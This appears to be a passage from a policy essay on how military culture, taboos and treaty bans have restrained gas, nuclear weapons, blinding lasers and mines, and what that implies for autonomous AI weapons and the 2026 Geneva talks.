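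The US Navy fits the cultural explanation even less well. Its officers, too, put the battleship first and had not trained their submarine crews to hunt merchant ships. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Its submarines performed poorly at first, partly because of faulty torpedoes and cautious captains, but went on to sink more than half of the Japanese merchant ships lost in the war. Peacetime habits therefore affected how well the navy fought, but did not stop it from breaking the rule when the gain was large.

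Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation for restraint in using gas, and some of Legro's own evidence supports it. In 1942 British commanders ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China because they thought India was vulnerable. When Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops, the chiefs of staff were alarmed that the promise might start a gas war. Halder, too, seems to have feared that publicity about Jasło would lead to gas warfare.

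German leaders also overestimated their enemies' chemical weapons. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than mustard gas, and made thousands of tons of one, tabun. Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed the programme, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make such agents as well, but the Allies had none. With a correct estimate, Hitler would have known that Germany had an advantage, although the Allies could still have attacked German cities with older gases.

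The British army's dislike of gas was not absolute either. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the army's chief, Sir John Dill, proposed using mustard gas on German troops as they landed, and the government prepared to do it. In July 1944 Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider gas attacks on German cities. Their reply rested on both a professional judgement that gas was unlikely to be decisive and a fear that Germany would retaliate against British cities.

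The two explanations can reinforce each other. An army that dislikes gas spends little on it, is badly prepared for a gas war and so has more reason to fear one. Culture adds most to the explanation where fear of a gas war was weak. By 1944 India was no longer in much danger, but the British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. Legro makes a good case that culture affected how officers handled accidents and how soon restraint broke down. He has weaker evidence that culture could hold back a state that badly needed the weapon.

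### What armed services want from AI

Culture has already slowed some autonomous weapons. In 2013 the US Navy landed an experimental uncrewed jet, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier. Some officials and members of Congress wanted a long-range strike aircraft to follow it. In 2016 the navy decided instead to develop an uncrewed refuelling tanker to extend the range of its piloted fighters. The navy had practical reasons, including cost and a shortage of tankers, but the choice also suited a service in which fighter pilots hold many senior posts.

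The war in Ukraine has weakened that kind of resistance. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. A separate branch gives drone officers their own budget, schools and promotions, much as the U-boat arm gave ambitious German officers a career. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside piloted fighters, keeping a pilot in charge. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American services to put AI at the centre of how they fight.

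Officers still have a professional interest in deciding when to open fire, so a rule requiring commanders to approve attacks would fit what many of them already believe. Limits on the general capability of AI models have no such support. A more capable model could improve intelligence, planning and logistics in every service, and no military tradition treats it as dishonourable or clumsy.

Legro's argument about accidents may matter more. If an autonomous drone crosses a border and kills soldiers, the soldiers' government will ask its own officers whether the attack was ordered or was a malfunction. Officers whose plans rely on fast autonomous attacks will tend to conclude that it was ordered and to recommend a fast response.

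### The AI companies and the Pentagon

Legro thought armed services had great influence in wartime partly because they had a near-monopoly on expertise about the use of force. With advanced AI, much of the expertise belongs to private companies, whose staff have their own beliefs about how their work should be used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Defense Department analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the department continued Maven with other suppliers. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, a year after OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies.

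The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went much further. Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 but would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require contracts that permitted any lawful use, and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to control them.

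On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although the contract allowed all lawful purposes.

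Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. As of April, Anthropic was excluded from Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies.

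The Defense Department lost a supplier because of the company's beliefs but did not give up either use. Britain had no other navy to turn to when the Royal Navy thought little of submarines, but the department could turn to OpenAI within hours. A company's refusal can therefore restrain a government only if the company's competitors also refuse or have nothing as good to offer. Company policies can also change much faster than military traditions. Google's promise lasted less than seven years, while the RAF's belief in bombing had survived for two decades before Churchill acted on it.

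## Taboos against using nuclear and chemical weapons

The officers who disliked gas belonged to particular armies, but many governments and publics can also share a belief that a weapon is unacceptable. A taboo is a norm so strong that people feel breaking it is wrong in itself, whatever the gain. The best-known argument that such taboos exist is in *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald in Katzenstein (1996), *The Culture of National Security*.

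In their account, a taboo can remove a weapon from discussion, so that officials never ask for a study of it and troops never train with it. It can make restraint part of how a country sees itself, so that using the weapon marks a government as uncivilised. The taboo can also mean that a government that uses the weapon loses allies, votes and the ability to lead, even when the victim cannot retaliate.

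In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) distinguishes leaders who hold back because others would be outraged from leaders who themselves think using nuclear weapons is wrong. Only the second group observes a taboo in the strict sense. The first group weighs other people's outrage against the military benefit, and may accept that outrage if the war is going badly enough.

Fear of retaliation can also keep states from using nuclear and chemical weapons, so the useful evidence for a taboo comes from wars in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind. Private records also help, because a leader who mentions a taboo in a closed meeting is not trying to impress the public.

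### How gas became unacceptable

The Hague declaration of 1899 banned poison gas shells before they existed, and delegates accepted it largely because they didn't expect the promise to matter. It failed to prevent gas warfare in 1915, but it gave later diplomats a ban to reaffirm.

After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries, seeking tariffs, and the armies' gas departments, trying to survive, exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening scenarios. The resulting alarm put a ban back on the agenda. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban on first use anyway. Delegates accepted it, partly because they thought it added little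 to the older rules. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

Price argues that the taboo owes a lot to accident and does not follow from the nature of gas, which is easier to defend against than most new weapons. At first, people disputed that gas was especially cruel. Germany argued in 1915 that chlorine was no worse than shellfire. Senator David Reed, opposing the Geneva Protocol, told the US Senate that the ban would force American troops to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could otherwise blind "for an hour or so". Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by arguing that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation, rather than that gas was humane.

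That excuse had some basis in the early rules, since the 1899 declaration bound its signatories only in wars with each other. But Ethiopia also had no gas, so the absence of any threat of retaliation explains the case just as well. Price and Tannenwald therefore list wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation and did not, including the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the American war in Vietnam. Vietnam and Algeria are doubtful examples. American troops in Vietnam used large amounts of tear gas, often to drive fighters out of tunnels, and the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented French units using irritant gas in Algerian caves, where it killed people. The taboo was firmer for mustard gas and nerve agents than for gas in general.

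### Korea and Vietnam

There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon, and about 80 per cent of Americans approved of its use.

Five years later American leaders were more hesitant. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States faced a possible rout, and the Soviet Union had little ability to strike back at American territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were cautious for military reasons. The stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and they thought that if the bomb failed to decide the battle, no one would fear it afterwards. A State Department official added that foreigners had come to see the bomb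 as a "peculiar monster", so using it would seriously harm the United States even if ordinary bombs could have caused the same destruction. After President Harry Truman implied at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Truman later said that he could not have ordered the slaughter of 25 million people. Yet in April 1951 his new commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the country.

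President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to treat the atomic bomb as "simply another weapon". His National Security Council discussed using it seven times in the spring of 1953. In March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled them out for the moment, and complained about spending vast sums on weapons the country could not use. This is Tannenwald's best evidence, because both men resented the constraint and were speaking privately. But in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so no one knows whether Eisenhower would have used them despite world opinion.

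By the Vietnam War, the United States had many small nuclear warheads that it could have used against bridges, ports and supply routes. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. Robert McNamara told colleagues in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case for considering their use. But Eisenhower, whom Johnson consulted in February 1965, recommended using nuclear weapons if China intervened and said the United States should not feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War (Tannenwald, 2003, *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*).

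In an unusually clear example of the taboo, State Department planners in 1965 objected to using nuclear explosions regardless of the damage they would do. The weapons physicist Samuel Cohen had described to them some devices in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners rejected them all, even a version in which the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States.

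Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff worked on Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, and studied nuclear strikes on North Vietnam's railway links with China. He cancelled the plan after huge anti-war protests that October. The protesters opposed escalation of any kind, so the nuclear taboo does not fully explain his decision.

### Prudence and poor utility

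A rival view holds that non-use is a tradition, which leaders maintain out of prudence. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), stresses their concern for their reputation and for the precedent that using the weapons would set. *Containing the Atom*, a study of the American official Paul Nitze, also describes non-use as a tradition, one less constraining than a universal taboo. The tradition leaves room for threats. The Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against most states without them but continued to threaten states that had them. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan whose final stage was general nuclear war.

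Sceptics add that the weapons were often of little military use. In a study finished in 1967, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues left morality aside and still advised against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They argued that troops hidden in forest made poor targets and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. American leaders also feared that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war, even if China did not use nuclear weapons itself.

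Price and Tannenwald answer that because no one used the weapons, people assume in hindsight that they had little military value. In Korea, officers who wanted to use the bomb found many more targets than those who opposed it. Troops were unready for nuclear battle partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for it. A government would not spend so heavily on conventional substitutes if it regarded a small nuclear bomb as just a more powerful explosive.

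The argument that the nuclear taboo itself led to a shortage of targets, poor training and the search for substitutes is partly persuasive, but it can make the theory impossible to refute, because every practical reason for restraint can then be counted as an effect of the taboo. The evidence supports the narrower claim that stigma made nuclear use politically damaging from about 1950, and that by the 1960s some senior officials thought it wrong. However, no American president has had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing something he considered vital.

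### What Americans tell pollsters

Survey experiments can test the taboo more directly by varying what nuclear use would achieve. If people hold a true taboo, a greater military advantage should not easily change their minds, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explained when reporting early results from one such study.

For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed several hundred American adults a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria and the president could destroy the site with nuclear or conventional missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians, and the nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. When the conventional strike had the same chance, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose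 to 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 per cent, and to a slight majority when it fell to 45 per cent. Most of those who still preferred conventional missiles had the practical worry that a nuclear strike would set a precedent other states might follow.

Sagan and Valentino used a higher-stakes scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and an American invasion had stalled. The president could push on to Tehran, losing about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Different groups of respondents read different versions of the scenario.

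| Version of the choice | Share preferring to bomb the city |
|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% |
| Nuclear bomb, 2 million civilians killed | 48% |
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |
| Nuclear bomb, 100,000 killed, with a compromise peace as the alternative to a ground war | 40% |

The 11-point gap between the first and third rows roughly measures how much the nuclear weapon itself put people off. It is much smaller than a taboo should produce. Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty lowered support by only eight points, so respondents were not firmly committed to protecting civilians either.

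Later studies support some of these findings and qualify others. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable willingness to use nuclear weapons among the British, French and Israeli publics as well. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found that support for the bombing fell when the questionnaire drew attention to law and ethics, as real debates would. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that invented scenarios remove political stakes and context, so they built an experiment around remarks Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

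The public also does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly examined Cold War war games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Leaders must also consider foreign governments. A Cold War analysis quoted in Schwartz (2024) predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt it was just. The surveys therefore weaken the claim that voters would stop a president, but are weaker evidence about whether allies or the president's own staff would.

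### When two sacred values collide

The Iran experiment asked people to choose between two strong moral commitments, sparing civilians and saving their own country's soldiers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), call a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. People are outraged when someone proposes to trade a sacred value for money or convenience. They are much more willing to debate giving up one sacred value to protect another, and to forgive the person who has to choose.

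In May 1945, American troops were suffering heavy losses on Okinawa, where Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels. On 29 May, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the army use gas, perhaps mustard, on isolated pockets of resistance. He argued that gas was "no less humane than phosphorous and flame throwers" and that the army need not use it near civilians. He thought the government could deal with public opinion.

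In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japanese troops. American tests had shown that gas would work against caves, and Japan had little ability to respond in kind. But President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, thought the promise still held. The war ended before anyone settled the question. The taboo kept gas out of the Pacific war while casualties were bearable, but it did not stop Marshall from proposing gas once he could argue that it would save his men. The atomic bomb, which had no taboo around it yet, met far less resistance that summer.

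### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added nerve agents the next year. Iran had no comparable weapons and was fighting with large numbers of lightly protected infantry. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name, but Iraq faced no penalty. The United States feared an Iranian victory and kept helping Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people.

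Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price says these denials helped in a curious way to keep gas use aberrant, because Iraq did not revive the old claim that gas was humane. But a state can deny a violation simply to avoid sanctions, so the agreements that followed are a better sign that the taboo recovered. Governments met in Paris in 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, and in 1993 they opened for signature the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections.

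In August 2013 the Syrian government fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at suburbs of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By then the war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with other weapons, and critics asked why gas should matter so much more. Price replied in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that he did not think gas was necessarily a more horrible way to die, but that the taboo was still worth upholding. He accepted that it had a drawback, since singling out gas helps make other weapons look normal.

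Syria kept some of its chemicals and went on using chlorine and sarin. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in 2017 and struck again in 2018 with Britain and France. Punishment came late and only for the worst attacks, but Syria faced harsher punishment for its violations than Iraq had.

In Ukraine, the use of milder chemical agents has eroded the taboo. The US government concluded in May 2024 that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In reports from November 2024 to June 2025, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed tear gas in samples from the front but did not assign blame. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russia's use of such agents had become widespread.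 Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents by then, and the Dutch linked at least three deaths directly to them. Russia denies the allegations.

Drones or shells often kill soldiers whom gas has driven out of a trench, so the number killed directly by gas understates its effect. Russia's past arsenals included much more powerful agents, which it does not appear to have used on the battlefield. This suggests that part of the taboo still holds, but it may not last, since the use of tear gas in 1914 prepared the way for chlorine.

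### What a taboo on AI could cover

Both taboos developed against using the weapons, and neither prevented states from possessing them. Gas stockpiles remained legal for seven decades after the Geneva Protocol, and the nuclear powers built most of their warheads while the nuclear taboo was growing stronger. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being detonated, but an AI model is worth little unless someone runs it. AI models also have too many civilian uses for a general taboo on running them, so a taboo would have to apply to particular uses.

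A taboo also needs a line that everyone can recognise. Cohen's audience knew at once that his devices were nuclear. Letting software order a nuclear launch would be similarly easy to recognise, and few people would defend it. Killing without human approval is harder to identify, because a tired operator who accepts every target a computer suggests has technically approved each attack. A taboo on fully autonomous killing might even make this routine approval respectable, much as the stigma on gas did for high explosive.

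The taboos against chemical and nuclear weapons drew on memorable images of blinded soldiers and the ruins of Hiroshima. Harm from AI may not produce comparable images, because its cause can be hard to see. A bomb that hits the wrong house because of a model's mistake looks like any other bomb, and a power cut may have many possible causes. If the first disaster clearly caused by AI came from a system that nobody could control, it might be too late to learn from it. The 1899 declaration offers some reason to write rules early. It did not prevent gas warfare in 1915, but diplomats could build on it once people had seen what gas did.

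## Treaty bans, from blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

Governments sometimes agree to ban a weapon instead of limiting its numbers. They may do this to confirm an existing taboo, as they did with gas in the Geneva Protocol, or to stop a weapon before anyone has used it much. Some bans have held for decades, while others failed within months of a war starting. Four conditions seem to help a ban last.

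A ban is more likely to last if it draws a clear line. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. In 1907, for example, governments forbade the bombing of "undefended" towns but left each air force to decide which towns counted as undefended. A ban is also easier to keep if armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon, because commanders then don't have to rewrite their war plans.

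A ban is also more likely to last if there are few states whose violation would make the others give up. If each such state independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the ban, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two states but only about 35 per cent with ten. Finally, campaigners need a harm they can show to voters and ministers, because few politicians will work to ban a weapon the public hasn't heard of.

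Scholars drew these conditions from a few cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the list is a guide rather than a tested theory.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these could accidentally damage eyes. Some governments also wanted lasers designed to damage eyesight. Britain sent lasers to the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots, but did not use them. By 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind, and a Chinese state company was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes from kilometres away.

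Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and officers to study the weapons. It could argue that doctors cannot repair a retina burned by a laser, and that few injuries disable a person so completely. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when its defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Cheap lasers in enemy hands would have been a serious danger to American pilots and gunners. The Army dropped its rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

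In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the ban as Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Protocol IV forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's functions, but it does not limit a laser's power.

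A power limit would have been hard to write. The eye's lens focuses a beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so even a military rangefinder can blind someone. The danger also depends on distance, because a beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance once it is spreading steadily. A laser that only dazzles a soldier at 500 metres is a hundred times as intense at 50 metres. A limit low enough to protect everyone's eyes would have outlawed equipment that armies already relied on.

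Because the protocol bans only lasers designed to blind permanently, states may still aim other lasers at gunsights and cameras, even if this happens to blind the person behind them, and may dazzle people temporarily. They may also develop and stockpile blinding lasers. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of briefly blinding some of its sailors with a laser. China denied it, but the protocol doesn't cover temporary blindness anyway. A state accused of a violation can also reply that it designed the laser for something else, and no inspector has a right to see the designs.

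Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless judged in 2023 that the ban had worked. Most of the conditions that help a ban succeed were present: the weapon was not yet in general use, the harm was easy to imagine, and few states had advanced programmes. The ban is weak evidence that states will give up valuable weapons, though, because a soldier who can keep a laser aimed at an enemy's face can usually shoot him instead.

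### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire. Almost every army stocked them when campaigners set out to ban them. In the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, mostly civilians and often long after the fighting had ended. Campaigners could take ministers to hospitals full of amputees. They also challenged the military case for the mines. In a 1996 study for the ICRC, a retired British brigadier concluded that they had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a battle.

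The CCW works by consensus, and in 1996 its members agreed only to tighten the rules on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited all willing governments to return to Ottawa within about a year and sign a complete ban. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997. The treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks within four years.

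MAG, a mine-clearance charity, credits the mine ban with inspiring the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, many of which fail to go off and later act like mines. The CCW's member states again could not agree, so willing states negotiated elsewhere. They defined the ban by technical features. A weapon is exempt only if it contains fewer than ten explosives and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can seek a single target, and has devices that destroy or disable it if it fails.

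The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty. Members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The stigma also seems to have affected some non-members. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines as well. Russia has used both weapons widely in Ukraine.

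### Why five countries left the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that the military threat had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, whose land border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, gave similar reasons. The governments promised to keep observing the other laws of war. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

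The war in Ukraine had changed the estimate of what mines could do. In 2023, deep Russian minefields badly slowed a Ukrainian offensive. Many of the mines were anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, but anti-personnel mines among them made it deadly for soldiers to clear a path by hand. Critics of the withdrawals reply that an army can use artillery and drones to keep anti-tank mines from being cleared, and that the defenders' own citizens are the most likely to step on the new mines. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, but its border is much shorter and less populated.

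Russia had never joined, so the five governments had always known that it would not reciprocate their restraint. That restraint depended on their belief that they were unlikely to need mines, which they abandoned after the invasion. A state's willingness to ban mines when it feels safe is therefore poor evidence of what it will do under threat.

The treaty's exit rule may have hurried them. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it takes effect only when the war ends. A government that expects an attack therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

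The treaty still has more than 150 members after the five departures, and the five gave notice and followed the withdrawal procedure. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use, production and acquisition of mines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The departing states will need time to rebuild the stocks they destroyed, so the ban delayed their rearmament but could not prevent it.

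### Autonomous weapons in war

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2014, when most of the weapons they had in mind did not exist. Weapons with limited autonomy did, and American warships have carried one, the Phalanx, since about 1980. It is a gun that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them without further orders. It defends a small space against targets that are rarely mistaken for anything else.

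Drones are taking autonomy into more confusing settings. In one common arrangement, an operator picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The drone is not fully autonomous, because a human selected the target. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

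Outsiders can seldom tell an autonomous weapon from one that needs a human operator's approval to strike. A drone's wreckage does not show whether an operator approved the target, and a software update can quickly remove the need for approval.

### The arguments over a treaty

In 2021 an American official rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The American position has changed little since. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a working paper that the United States submitted on 4 November 2026. In that paper, the United States argues that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively cruel, and that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the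 danger to civilians. It also argues that non-binding rules would be quicker to adopt and update. Breaking Defense (2023) described an earlier American worry that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it.

Some of this is persuasive. A drone that recognises a tank may well kill fewer bystanders than a salvo of unguided shells. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that dozens of governments endorsed within months, which supports the claim about speed. But the declaration doesn't ban any weapons, and the possible benefits of some autonomous weapons don't justify permitting others that behave in ways their users can't predict.

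Campaigners answer that the laws of war depend on a person who judges each attack and can be held responsible for it. If software picks the wrong target, the commander may not have foreseen the mistake and the programmer may never have known about the attack. Campaigners also warn that such weapons could misidentify people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

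The disagreement is partly about which weapons a treaty would cover. In a submission to the UN, the United States observed that governments expected different results because they had different weapons in mind. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines these as weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off, which hardly any army would want.

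A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people would be narrower. Like the laser protocol, it would prohibit a purpose but not the underlying technology. Permitted systems could therefore be converted to the banned use, and this weakness would be worse than in the protocol because reprogramming a drone to select different targets is much easier than rebuilding a laser.

### Five days in Geneva

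The CCW's 128 members held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. An expert group led by a Dutch chairman had prepared for the conference, and on 4 September it adopted by consensus a text describing lethal autonomous weapons. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

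A group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted the experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. The conference's Swiss president suggested two years. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document. Russia and Israel also opposed a binding document.

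Supporters were in the majority. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders, and cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that backed a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But a majority was not enough, because the consensus rule let any member block an agreement, and at least two were certain to object. Even if each of 128 members had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none would object would be about 28 per cent.

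*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text over a week of talks. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that was. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, a draft would have had the experts "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

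The result was an instruction for the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group's earlier mandates used similar phrases, as quoted in a United Nations (2022) document and in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

| Year of mandate | What the experts were to produce by consensus | What governments left open |
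|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "possible measures" | Whether there would be an instrument at all |
| 2023 | "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | Whether anyone would turn the elements into an agreement |
| 2026 | "an instrument" | Whether it will be binding and whether it will forbid anything |

No state has to change its weapons, pause their development or stop using them while the experts work. Any member can block the experts' text. The members will then decide whether it becomes a protocol, which would bind only the states that ratify it. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. As the Swiss say, the wording has come closer to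 a finished document over five years, but armies have moved towards autonomous weapons much faster.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, points out that a majority of CCW members, 65 or more, can call a conference under Article 8 to negotiate a new protocol. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did. Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem will have to do this.

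Such a treaty could set a clear standard, and some non-members might come to respect it, as the United States partly did with mines. But states are already competing to develop these weapons. Ukraine and Russia are fighting with weapons close to the disputed threshold for autonomy, many countries can build cheap drones, and several of the strongest military powers would stay out. Members with dangerous neighbours would have the same reasons to leave as Finland and Poland had for leaving the mine ban.

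### Biden, Xi and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear decisions in Lima on 16 November 2024, after ten years of talks on autonomous weapons. The statement needed agreement from only two governments, created no legal obligation and did not cover conventional weapons. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and a leader with a nuclear arsenal has little wish to give a machine control of it.

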